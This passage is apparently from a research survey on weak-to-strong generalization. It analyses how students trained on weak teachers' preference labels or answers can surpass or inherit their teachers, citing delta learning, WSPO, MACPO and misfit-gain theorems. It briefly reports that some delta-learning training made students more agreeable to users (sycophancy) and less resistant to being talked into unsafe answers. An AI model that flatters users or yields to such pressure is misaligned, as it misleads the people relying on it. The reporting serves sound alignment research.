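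Blind-spot errors may come from the teacher even though it had no firm view on those pairs. When labels omit the teacher's confidence, a score of 0.49 for the right answer is recorded simply as a preference for the wrong one. The student may learn from many such labels and become confident where the teacher was nearly neutral. The definition of blind-spot errors also includes pairs on which the teacher slightly favored the right answer. Separating inherited errors from new ones would require splitting the cases by which answer the teacher preferred, and the human labels would still need checking.

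### A test with repeated expert labels

Several expert judgments per pair would show which of the teacher's apparent mistakes are real. If the teacher matches human labels on the HH-RLHF test set about as often as it did in training, it disagrees with them on roughly 4,300 of the 11,000 pairs. One could draw 1,000 of these at random and have nine experts judge each pair independently, with the answers in random order and all earlier verdicts hidden. A pair would have a clear winner if at least eight experts chose the same answer, which would happen on only 4% of pairs if they all guessed. The rest would count as too close to call. The original label shouldn't count as a tenth vote, because labels are wrong more often than usual on pairs where they disagree with the teacher.

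One would take the pairs where experts clearly reject the teacher's verdict and count how often the student repeats that verdict, then do the same for the student trained on human labels. Suppose there are 400 such pairs, and the first student repeats 40% of the teacher's mistakes and the second 25%. The 15-point difference would be the best estimate of how much copying the weak labels caused. Its standard error would be about three points, but that leaves out variation between training runs, so the comparison would be worth repeating with several students.

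This sample would miss most of the student's new errors, because they occur where the teacher and the original label agree. To find out which model is the better judge, the experts should instead look at pairs on which the student and teacher disagree, whatever the original label says. Pairs on which the two models agree can't affect the difference in their accuracy. In the example with 200 pairs, the models disagree on 40. Experts who made no mistakes would side with the student on 36 of these and with the teacher on 4, while the original labels match the student on only 28 and the teacher on 12.

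Such a test needs far fewer labels than training does. Nine judgments on each of 1,000 pairs make 9,000 labels, less than a fifth of the human labels used to train Tao and Li's teacher. Li and Cai reach a similar conclusion for linear students choosing among several teachers, where the number of clean labels needed depends on how much the models' outputs leave undetermined, not on the size of the student's representation.

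## Can the student surpass a teacher whose own answers or behaviour it is trained on?

The student can surpass such a teacher, mostly when it learns from a difference, such as the difference between two weak models' answers. When it only learns to reproduce a weak model's text, it tends to end up about as good as that model, or worse. In Tao and Li's experiments, the teacher chose between answers it hadn't written. Other researchers have trained students on answers that weak models wrote, or on the way alignment changed a weak model's behaviour. These are harder tests of imitation, because a student that copied its teacher perfectly would write no better than the teacher.

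*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) gives a direct example of this limit. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the teacher was the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each score is the average of four win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two sets of open-ended requests. On both, a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Before training, the student scored 35.2 and the teacher 22.8. After SFT on the teacher's answers, the student fell to 23.4. When the teacher was first trained with DPO, its own score rose to 37.8, and SFT on its answers left the student at 35.9. With Llama models, the students ended up several points below their teachers.

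The student that fell to 23.4 still beat its teacher by 0.6 points, although training had lowered its score by nearly 12. So a student's lead over its teacher means little without the student's score before training.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained students on preference pairs in which weak models wrote both answers. Let $\mu(x,y)$ measure how good answer $y$ is for prompt $x$. The hypothesis is that for some pairs with $\mu(x,y^+) > \mu(x,y^-)$, preference training lifts the student above $\mu(x,y^+)$, even though SFT on $y^+$ doesn't help because the student already does at least as well as $y^+$.

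A student trained with DPO can surpass its teacher because DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. This raises and lowers the likelihood of their shared faults by similar amounts, so the student mostly learns how the answers differ.

In the simplest experiment, "better" just meant having more section headings in bold. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 of them per answer before training.

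| Training | Bold headings in the training answers | Bold headings the student then used |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

None of the answers in these runs had more than three headings, so the student cannot have reached 81 by copying them. But no reader would want 81 headings, and the student had begun to turn nearly every word into a heading. The pairs trained it to use more headings without setting a limit. SFT can overshoot too. A student trained with SFT on answers with nine headings used 24.6.

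A second experiment tested general quality. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, so the training data contained no answer better than it could already write. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preferences reversed lowered it to 63.2. The order of these results fits the hypothesis, but a gain of 0.4 points is small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

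Geng and colleagues also removed from UltraFeedback all answers written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised that model's average score from 57.8 to 59.0, while SFT on the preferred answers lowered it to 54.0. Although weaker models wrote these answers, GPT-4 judged them.

#### The large-scale test

The main experiment built its preference data without any model judging the answers. It started from Tülu 3, a published recipe for training a model with eight billion parameters. The recipe's preference data normally include answers from models of around 70 billion parameters and verdicts from GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues took the Tülu model after its SFT stage and built about 265,000 new pairs for it. A small model wrote every preferred answer, and the next smaller model in the same family wrote every rejected one. When they checked the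 assumption that the larger model's answer is better, GPT-4o agreed on 80.5% of pairs in their best dataset.

These are the averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Writer of the preferred answers | Untuned student | Trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.5 | 57.2 | 61.1 |
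| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 45.8 | 57.2 | 59.3 |

Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which has stronger supervision, gave 63.0. In the first row, the untuned student was level with the better of its two teachers, and after training it led by 5.9 points. This is good evidence that a student can outperform a model whose answers it trained on. In the last row, the student was already 11.4 points ahead before training, so only its gain of 2.1 points can be credited to training.

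Most of the 11 benchmarks have answer keys or automatic checks, so their scores depend less on a grader's taste than gold reward does. Before training, the student trailed its teacher, Qwen2.5 3B, on seven of the 11, and after training it led on three of those seven. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it went from 76.0 to 83.4, against the teacher's 77.7. On AlpacaEval 2 it went from 12.2 to 36.1, against 17.8, and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it finished half a point ahead. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it improved from 31.2 to 42.6 but stayed far below the teacher's 63.1. It also stayed behind on both coding tests.

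A different student, OLMo-2-7B, improved from 50.0 to 55.0 when trained on answers from the same two Qwen models. That matched its score with its original preference data but was still below the teacher's 57.5.

#### Which differences help?

Geng and colleagues repeated the main experiment with all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. The student's results improved as the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers mattered much less once it reached the student's level. The best run with answers from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. However, the Tülu student had already had SFT on strong data and may have had little to gain from more.

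Training a student to prefer a larger model's answers to a smaller one's doesn't always improve it, so size is evidently a crude guide to which differences a student can use. The student got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also found small gains with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct as the student. Three datasets, each built from a single pair of models, raised its average over seven benchmarks by 0.15 to 1.32 points, while a mixed dataset raised it by 3.18.

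*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, is more encouraging. Its developers first tried to improve their preference data by using better models to write the answers, but this brought no gain. Selecting pairs with a large difference between the two answers did improve results, and adding delta-learning pairs improved them further.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for a much simpler learner, a linear classifier. Vectors of length one represent the true rule $\theta^*$, the student and the two teachers, and a model's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction $\theta_c - \theta_r$. The part of this movement that points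 towards the truth is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The student can improve if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly chosen pairs of teachers will improve it, provided the vectors have more than 2,000 dimensions.

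Random teachers make $s$ small because, in so many dimensions, their errors are almost unrelated to the student's. Language models are not random in this way. Goel and colleagues found that capable models make similar mistakes, which could make $s$ larger. The useful term also shrinks as the student improves. With the same two teachers, it falls from 0.096 for a student that is 80% accurate to 0.007 for one that is 95% accurate, so a very good student has little to gain and is easier to mislead.

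#### When the better teacher has the worse habit

The larger of two weak models may be worse in some respects, and the student can learn those weaknesses. Qwen2.5 3B resists attempts to talk it into unsafe answers less well than Qwen2.5 1.5B, averaging 57.6 against 71.1. After learning to prefer the larger model's answers, the Tülu student's score dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student learned this difference between the two models. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pair, where the larger model was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the original Tülu data. They think the prompts, which all these datasets share, also contributed. Even after the drop to 74.7, the student scored 17 points higher than the teacher whose answers it had learned to prefer.

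*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem. Training on delta-learning pairs can make a student more inclined to agree with users, even when the content of the pairs has nothing to do with agreeing.

### Learning how alignment changed a weak model

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, used the weak model's behaviour as the training signal instead of its text. Their method (WSPO) compares a weak model before and after alignment and teaches the student to change in the same way. The student trains on ordinary answers from a dataset, and it doesn't need pairs. For each answer $y$, WSPO minimises

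$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi^{\text{strong}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{strong}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length. The second logarithm is the weak model's implicit reward without the constant $\beta$. The first is the corresponding change in the student, and the loss is zero when that change equals the weak model's change divided by $\gamma$.

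Zhu and colleagues report that the strong model amplifies the alignment it receives from the weak one, but they leave the reason open. The choice of $\gamma$ may be part of it. Suppose alignment raised the weak model's log-probability for an answer by 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the student's target is also a rise of 2, but with $\gamma = 0.1$, the value they chose for their dialogue experiment, it is a rise of 20. A setting below 1 therefore trains the student towards a larger change than the teacher underwent. Whether this larger change improves the answers has to be judged from the scores.

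In the main test, Qwen2 models with 1.5 billion parameters taught models with seven billion. In one setting, the teacher and student were both base models that first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the other, both were the developer's finished Instruct versions. Language models graded the answers, giving win rates on Arena-Hard and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations with follow-up questions.

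| | Base, Arena-Hard | Base, MT-Bench | Instruct, Arena-Hard | Instruct, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model before alignment | 0.9% | 4.68 | 2.4% | 5.05 |
| Weak model after alignment | 2.6% | 5.03 | 4.0% | 5.60 |
| Untuned student | 5.3% | 5.86 | 39.7% | 7.19 |
| Student after DPO on the preference data | 10.7% | 6.70 | 39.3% | 7.26 |
| Student after WSPO | 29.0% | 7.00 | 49.6% | 7.33 |

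Before tuning, the student already outperformed the aligned weak model in every column, and its win rate in the Instruct setting was ten times as high, so surpassing the teacher proves nothing here. The student's 9.9-point gain in that setting is more impressive, because DPO on the same preference data had produced no gain.

Amplification is harder to establish. In the Instruct setting, the weak model gained 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and the student 9.9, but a model that rarely wins has to improve a lot to gain one point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the right comparison is between the odds of winning. Alignment multiplied the weak model's odds by 1.7 and the student's by 1.5, so the student gained slightly less by this measure. In the Base setting, the student gained more, with its odds multiplied by 7.3 and the weak model's by 2.9.

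Zhu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the student doesn't merely imitate its teacher. In a toy experiment that rewarded summaries of 20 to 30 tokens, the student's summaries differed from the weak model's in their spread of lengths, though this doesn't show that they were better. The stronger evidence comes from five tests of knowledge and reasoning, on which the weak Instruct model averaged 50.5 and the strong one 65.5. After WSPO, the strong one averaged 66.6, so the student took on the effects of alignment without falling towards its teacher's level of knowledge.

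*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* used WSPO as a baseline with newer models and did not reproduce the gains. Both students got worse, with the Qwen2.5 student's average win rate dropping from 35.2 to 25.6 and the Llama student's from 26.5 to 18.1. A poor choice of $\gamma$ may have caused the drop, but even so, the method doesn't work reliably without careful tuning.

WSPO is easy to confuse with "weak-to-strong extrapolation" (ExPO), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024. ExPO extends the change that alignment made to a model's weights, and has no student that learns from a weaker teacher.

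### Weak answers that exaggerate the effect of alignment

The method that *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* proposes also starts from a weak model before and after alignment, but uses the difference to produce better text. While the weak model writes, each possible next token gets the score

$$g = (1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}}{\pi_{\text{before}}} + \alpha\log\pi_{\text{after}}$$

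where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and tokens that the aligned model finds very unlikely are ruled out. Suppose the aligned model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.2, and that before alignment the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.05. Ordinary sampling would favour the first. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the scores are −0.21 and 0.49, which makes the second token twice as likely as the first, because alignment had made the model so much fonder of it.

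The student goes through SFT on the resulting answers. It then trains with DPO to prefer them to answers of its own, which makes copying about as tempting as it could be. These are the average win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard:

| | Qwen2.5, 3B teaching 7B | Llama 3, 3B teaching 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher after DPO | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Weak model trained on its own contrastive answers | 45.5 | 34.6 |
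| Untuned student | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Student trained by Tao and Li's method | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| Student trained on contrastive answers | 52.7 | 41.6 |

(The paper prints an average of 29.6 for the Llama teacher, but its four win rates average 31.3.)

Both students scored below their aligned teachers before tuning and at least ten points above them afterwards. Some of that lead comes from the improved training text, which would have helped any model, so the fairest comparison is with the weak model trained on its own contrastive answers. The students beat that model by about seven points in each family. Longer answers may also have contributed, since the Qwen student's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 21.7 points before correcting for length but only 10.7 after.

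The table also compares the quality of the teacher's writing with the student's, which Tao and Li's own results do not. With Tao and Li's method, the Qwen student began 2.6 points behind its aligned teacher and finished 5.7 ahead. The Llama student finished 1.3 ahead, which is well within the uncertainty of the win rates. This was another team's rerun with different models and a language model as judge, but it is more direct evidence than Tao and Li's correlations of which model writes better.

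### Teachers and a student that train each other

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains the teachers as well as the student. Three weak models with seven or eight billion parameters taught Llama-2-70B. The student first went through SFT on a weak teacher's answers. Then, in each of three rounds, all the teachers answered the same questions, and the answer with the lowest perplexity under the student became the preferred one. The rejected answer came from a second copy of the student, which had learned to behave badly from weak models trained on bad answers. After the student had trained on these pairs, the teachers trained on pairs in which the student's answers were preferred.

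An appendix to *MACPO* compares the student directly with its teachers on 100 helpfulness questions, using a separate reward model to grade the answers from 0 to 100. The student scored 38.0, and its teachers scored between 42.3 and 42.9. The stage of training isn't given, but the student's score is close to the 38.3 it got on the full test set after SFT alone. If the figures do come from that stage, the student was slightly worse than its teachers after SFT, even though it was about ten times larger.

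After one round of preference training, the student scored 58.1 on the full test set. By then it had learned only from the teachers' original answers, so it had very probably surpassed the models that wrote them. It reached 69.8 by the third round, but the teachers had been learning from it by then, so comparing that score with their starting scores would overstate its lead. The main results also leave out the untuned 70-billion-parameter model, so they can't show how much of the student's final quality came from training.

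Lyu and colleagues also asked people to compare the student's answers to 100 helpfulness questions with those of another Llama-2-70B student, trained with the confidence loss. People preferred the first student's answers on 91 questions and the second's on three. Nobody judged the student against its teachers.

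## Why could weak labels carry a student past its teacher?

A student can outperform its weak teacher when it learns what most of the teacher's labels have in common and doesn't learn the teacher's errors. Errors that follow no pattern largely cancel out over thousands of labels, but the student learns a consistent bias more thoroughly as labels are added. Tao and Li's teacher seems to go wrong mostly on pairs whose answers are about equally good, so its errors do the student little harm. Under strict conditions, a student provably beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, but preference training doesn't meet those conditions.

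### Where the weak labels go wrong

The weak labels matched the human labels on 60.6% of pairs. On these pairs, the chosen answers had an average gold reward of 5.93 and the rejected answers 3.66, a gap of 2.27. On the other 39.4%, the teacher's choices averaged 5.17, only 0.36 below the human choices' average of 5.53.

Tao and Li conclude that the teacher errs mainly between answers that differ subtly. The average gap alone doesn't prove this, because large gaps in opposite directions would also average out to a small number. The gap was 3.57 points in the vegetable example, and 0.23, 1.31 and 1.78 in three more examples from the appendix. GPT-4's inconsistency is better evidence, since its repeated verdicts were close to chance on mismatched pairs (an average majority of 66%) but not on matched ones (84%).

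The teacher's choice had the higher gold reward on 44.3% of the mismatched pairs, and GPT-4 preferred it 46% of the time. Tao and Li take this to mean that the teacher chose better than the human in nearly half of these cases. But the figures don't show that people chose wrongly that often, because any third judge will side with the teacher about half the time if the two answers are about equally good. Rates of 44% and 46% are what one would expect from close pairs on which the human labels are slightly better.

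### Training on the errors alone

To find out how much the mismatches matter, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B on the matching weak labels alone, then on the mismatching ones alone. For comparison, they flipped a random 39.4% of the human labels to make a second set with the same error rate, and split it the same way.

The table also shows the gold rewards of the training answers. The rewards for the random sets are estimates based on the assumption that a random sample of pairs has the same averages as the whole dataset.

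| Training labels | Share matching human labels | Average gold reward of chosen answers | Lead over rejected answers | Student's gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, all | 60.6% | 5.63 | 1.23 | 4.84 |
| Weak, matching only | 100% | 5.93 | 2.27 | 4.78 |
| Weak, mismatching only | 0% | 5.17 | −0.36 | 4.01 |
| Random errors, all | 60.6% | about 5.16 | about 0.32 | 3.91 |
| Random errors, correct part | 100% | about 5.77 | about 1.52 | 4.57 |
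| Random errors, flipped part | 0% | about 4.23 | about −1.52 | 1.53 |

Removing the random errors from the weak labels raised the student's gold reward by 0.66, while removing the mismatches made almost no difference. The student trained only on flipped labels scored below the untuned base model, which scores about 2.2. SFT on rejected answers should still have taught it to answer questions, so the damage probably came from DPO, which pushed it away from clearly better answers.

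The lead over the rejected answers helps to explain the difference. Random flips fall on clear pairs as often as on close ones, and each flip on a clear pair turns a large lead into a large deficit. Over the whole random set, the average lead shrinks to

$$0.606 \times 1.52 - 0.394 \times 1.52 \approx 0.32$$

which is about a fifth of the lead under human labels. The weak labels keep about four fifths of it. Two sets of labels can therefore agree with people equally often and still differ greatly in how much they teach.

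Tao and Li describe the teacher's errors as more systematic than random noise. These errors seem to do less harm than random noise because they fall on close pairs, rather than because they are systematic. A teacher whose errors fell on clear pairs would be just as systematic, but its labels would be worse than randomly flipped ones.

The student's score also seems to depend on the quality of the answers it learned to reproduce in SFT. The mismatching weak labels contradict people on every pair, while the labels in the random set agree with people on 60.6% of pairs. Yet the chosen answers in the two sets have almost the same average gold reward, and the students scored 4.01 and 3.91 respectively. Because there are so few runs and the sets differ in size, this effect can't be separated from that of DPO.

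Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the paper gives only one score for each set of labels. If the variance between data splits is 0.12, as Tao and Li state, the difference between two separate runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5. The gap of 2.48 between the two students trained only on mismatches is far too large to be chance, but the gap of 0.66 could be. If they meant a standard deviation of 0.12, both gaps are much too large to be chance.

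A more basic limitation is that the same gold reward model scored both the training answers and the students, so any preference it shares with the teacher would raise the scores of both the weak labels and the students trained on them. In the appendix's pacemaker example, the teacher chose a long, detailed answer over a short, clear one, and the gold reward model also slightly preferred the long one. Their agreement doesn't show that the long answer was better. To check for a shared bias, people would have to compare answers from the students that scored 4.84 and 3.91, but Tao and Li report only gold rewards for these runs.

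### Why random errors average out

Suppose a share $p$ of people prefer answer A to answer B, and a teacher reports one person's preference but flips it at random with probability $\varepsilon$. The label then favours A with probability $p' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$, by the same arithmetic as for noisy test labels. Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

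As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, so $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is. The flips therefore weaken the preference without reversing it. If 90% of people prefer A and the teacher flips 39.4% of its labels, 58.5% of the labels still favour A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a student that fitted these labels perfectly would still rank A higher, but with a reward difference of 0.34 instead of the 2.2 it would learn from clean labels.

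The student trains on each pair only once, so the averaging has to happen across similar pairs. Suppose 101 pairs all pose the same choice, between an answer that addresses the question and one that evades it, and each label has a 60.6% chance of being right. The majority of the labels then has about a 98.5% chance of being right. A student that treats these pairs alike can follow the majority, and it will classify the next such pair much more reliably than a single label would.

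But averaging takes a lot of data. Detecting a preference that has shrunk to $1-2\varepsilon$ of its original size takes roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 22 times as many at this error rate. By this rough measure, 50,000 randomly flipped labels are about as useful as 2,000 clean ones. That may be why the random errors hurt Tao and Li's student even though they would cancel out with enough data.

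A real teacher gives the same label every time it scores the same pair, so its errors aren't random. They act like random errors only if the student can't learn the pattern in them.

### Why a consistent bias does not

Now suppose the teacher favours long answers. In the half of the pairs where the longer answer is better, the teacher is right 90% of the time, but in the other half it is right only 31.2% of the time. Its overall accuracy is still 60.6%.

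The formula still applies, but with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each kind of pair. Where the better answer is longer, $\varepsilon$ is 0.10 and most labels are right. Where it is shorter, $\varepsilon$ is 0.688, so $1-2\varepsilon$ is negative and most labels are wrong. A student that follows the majority will always choose the longer answer. It will be right on 50% of pairs, which is worse than its teacher, and more labels will only increase its confidence. With random errors at the same overall rate, the same student could approach 100%.

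The error rate of weak labels isn't enough to predict whether a student will improve on them. In initial experiments with different kinds of error, Burns and colleagues found that students improved more on weak labels when the errors were harder to imitate. The gold rewards in Tao and Li's experiments suggest that their teacher's errors are mostly hard to imitate, but only if the gold reward model doesn't share the teacher's biases.

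### When disagreement guarantees a gain

In general, a student that disagrees with its teacher may be better or worse. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a setting in which it can only be better. The models there predict a number, such as a quality score, and training minimises the squared error. Let $g$ be the true scores, $t$ the teacher's and $s$ the student's, and let $D(a,b)$ be the average squared difference between two sets of scores. The theorem is

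$$D(s,g) \le D(t,g) - D(s,t)$$

The student's true error is at most the teacher's true error minus the misfit, which is the error that remains after the student has fitted the teacher's scores as well as it can.

This holds under three conditions, however bad the teacher is. First, the functions available to the student must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also available. Training only a final linear layer, with the model's internal representation of the input kept fixed, satisfies this condition. Second, the true function must be among those available. Third, training must find the available function closest to the teacher's over the whole distribution of inputs.

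For the proof, one expands the square:

$$D(t,g) = D(s,g) + D(s,t) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g-s)(s-t)\big]$$

If the last term were negative, a small step from the student towards the truth would also move closer to the teacher. Convexity makes every function on the line segment between $s$ and $g$ available, so $s$ would not be the closest available function to the teacher, which is a contradiction. The last term is therefore zero or positive, and the inequality follows.

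Suppose a student can't tell two answers apart. It has to give them the same score, and the best fit is the average of the teacher's two scores.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 5 | |
| Teacher | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Student | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The student is two points away from the teacher on each answer, so the misfit is 4. The student's error of 1 equals the teacher's error of 5 minus the misfit. The student did better than the teacher because it couldn't reproduce a distinction that the teacher had drawn wrongly.

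If the true scores are 7 and 3 instead, the distinction is real and the student can't represent it, so the theorem no longer applies. The teacher's error is now 1 and the student's is 5. The misfit is still 4, but it is now the amount by which the student's error exceeds the teacher's. We can't tell from the two models' scores which case we are in.

#### Does the gain match the misfit in practice?

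Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain matched the misfit almost exactly on artificial data. They extended the theorem to students that can only approximate the truth and that train on a limited sample, which adds error terms to the bound. The gain also largely followed the misfit when they tested students on predicting molecular properties and on predicting the scores of essays by English learners, which is closer to judging answers.

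They also used the theorem to choose among students. For each of eight teachers, they subtracted the misfit from the teacher's error, then picked the student with the lowest result. This was the best student on two of three molecule datasets and the fourth best on the third. On one of the datasets where they picked the best student, all eight students had errors 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple theorem allows, compared with the best student's error of 1.07. On the other two datasets, the calculation sometimes gave a negative error, which is impossible. So the extra error terms are too large to ignore, and the misfit predicts the ranking of students better than the size of their gains.

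In another experiment, they swapped the two models so that the better one taught the worse one, and the misfit matched the student's loss. The same happened without a swap when they gave both models much less data for learning their representations. The larger network then learned a poorer representation than the smaller one, and disagreeing with its teacher made it worse. Whether disagreement improves a student therefore depends on the student's representation and can't be inferred from its size alone.

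### Extending the result to probabilities

Preference training uses probabilities and cross-entropy, where squared error doesn't apply. Two teams independently extended the theorem to this case: Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, and Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. Both measure the distance between models by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a yes-or-no question on which two models give "yes" the probabilities $a$ and $b$, it is

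$$\mathrm{KL}(a \,\|\, b) = a \log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The order of the two models matters. Ordinary cross-entropy training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(t \,\|\, s)$, with the teacher first. The new theorem needs the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, t)$. If the student minimises that, and the available functions again form a convex set containing the truth, then on average

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, s) \le \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, t) - \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, t)$$

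Suppose the true probability is 0.8 on each of two questions, and the teacher says 0.9 and 0.5. A student that has to give both questions the same probability settles on 0.75 under reverse KL. The teacher's error is 0.119, the misfit is 0.112, and the student's error is the difference, 0.007. Ordinary training would have settled on 0.70, with an error of 0.026 and a misfit of 0.102. That student also beats the teacher, but by less than the misfit, so the inequality fails. Ordinary training would have given the better result if the true probability had been 0.7, because it would have matched it exactly.

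Yao and colleagues give a different reason for using reverse KL, which is that it lets the student concentrate on outputs the teacher gives a high probability. Ordinary training forces the student to cover every output the teacher gives any real probability, including the teacher's least reliable predictions. In their experiments, students trained with reverse KL did better in most settings and coped better with noisy labels.

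They say the guarantee covers a model that trains only its last linear layer, but this is doubtful for classification. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that once a sigmoid turns such a layer's output into a probability, the available functions no longer form a convex set. To fix this, they train $k$ such layers at once and average their probabilities with learned weights, which adds an error term proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$.

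With 100 such layers, they had GPT-2 teach its larger relatives on four text classification datasets. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. They attribute this largely to the students being unable to represent the truth exactly, since even students trained on true labels kept a noticeable loss. They also stress that the theorem concerns the loss and guarantees nothing about accuracy.

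They left out HH-RLHF, the dataset Tao and Li used, because earlier weak-to-strong results on it were extremely noisy, and no model seemed to do better than guessing.

### Where preference training breaks the conditions

Tao and Li's student minimises a loss with the teacher's label in the first position, so the reverse-KL theorem doesn't apply. Changing the order wouldn't be enough, because their labels record only which answer the teacher preferred. This amounts to a probability of 0 or 1, and reverse KL becomes infinite if the student gives any probability to the other answer. Using reverse KL would require keeping the teacher's actual probabilities, and confidence weighting keeps part of that information.

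The convexity assumption also fails, because the training changes more than the final layer. This may be the less serious problem, since the gain still followed the misfit when Charikar and colleagues made the set of functions non-convex by adding a nonlinear step after the final layer. It is harder to know whether the student can represent the truth, because nobody has a clean record of which answers people would prefer on reflection.

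In the theorems, the student's and teacher's scores, the truth and the misfit are also all measured on the same scale and the same inputs. Tao and Li's R² compares how closely two models' written answers resemble a third text, so a lower R² doesn't imply a larger misfit. Even if every condition held, one couldn't calculate a gain by inserting 0.4888 into the inequality. The closest comparison is between the student's and teacher's implicit rewards for the same pairs, but these rewards are only comparable within a prompt.

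Yao and colleagues show a weaker result that holds more generally. The student's error differs from the teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement, measured by KL in either direction. This limits both how much the student can improve on the teacher and how much worse it can get. A student has to disagree with its teacher to improve on it, but outside the special conditions, disagreement alone doesn't guarantee that it has improved.

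### Could a strong enough student learn the errors too?

In all of these theorems, a student that can reproduce its teacher exactly has zero misfit and zero guaranteed gain. In the example with scores, a student able to tell the two answers apart would copy the teacher's 8 and 4 and inherit all of its error. The student therefore has to be able to represent the truth but unable to reproduce the teacher exactly.

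This leads to a simple argument against weak supervision. As students become more capable, they can represent more functions, eventually including the one their much smaller teacher computes. Training rewards a student for predicting the teacher's labels, so with enough labels its best prediction is whatever the teacher would have said, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues accept this argument for unlimited data, where they expect that simply fitting the weak labels would give perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

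The argument is sound in the limit, but we can't tell from it how close current models are to that limit. In the range that Burns and colleagues tested, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. A model may also fail to learn a function that it can represent. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with ample capacity still failed to match another model's predictions. Whether a student avoids its teacher's errors in practice depends on how long it trains, how its training is constrained and what it has already learned.

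#### Limited training

A student may learn the general task before it learns its teacher's errors. On text classification, Burns and colleagues could have raised PGR by 15 percentage points by stopping each run when the student was most accurate, but finding that point requires true labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which doesn't require true labels, would have raised PGR by about five points.

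*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains how a student can outperform its teacher in a small artificial problem. Each input contains easy signals, hard signals or both, along with noise. The teacher, a linear network, can learn the easy signals but can only guess when an input has only hard ones. The student has a hidden layer and could learn both. When inputs contain both signals, the teacher uses the easy signal to label them correctly, and the student learns the hard signal from the same examples. The student can then classify the inputs on which the teacher guesses.

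For example, a teacher might recognise polite answers but not correct ones. If polite answers are often also correct, the student may learn to recognise correctness from the teacher's labels, and use this to judge pairs in which both answers are equally polite.

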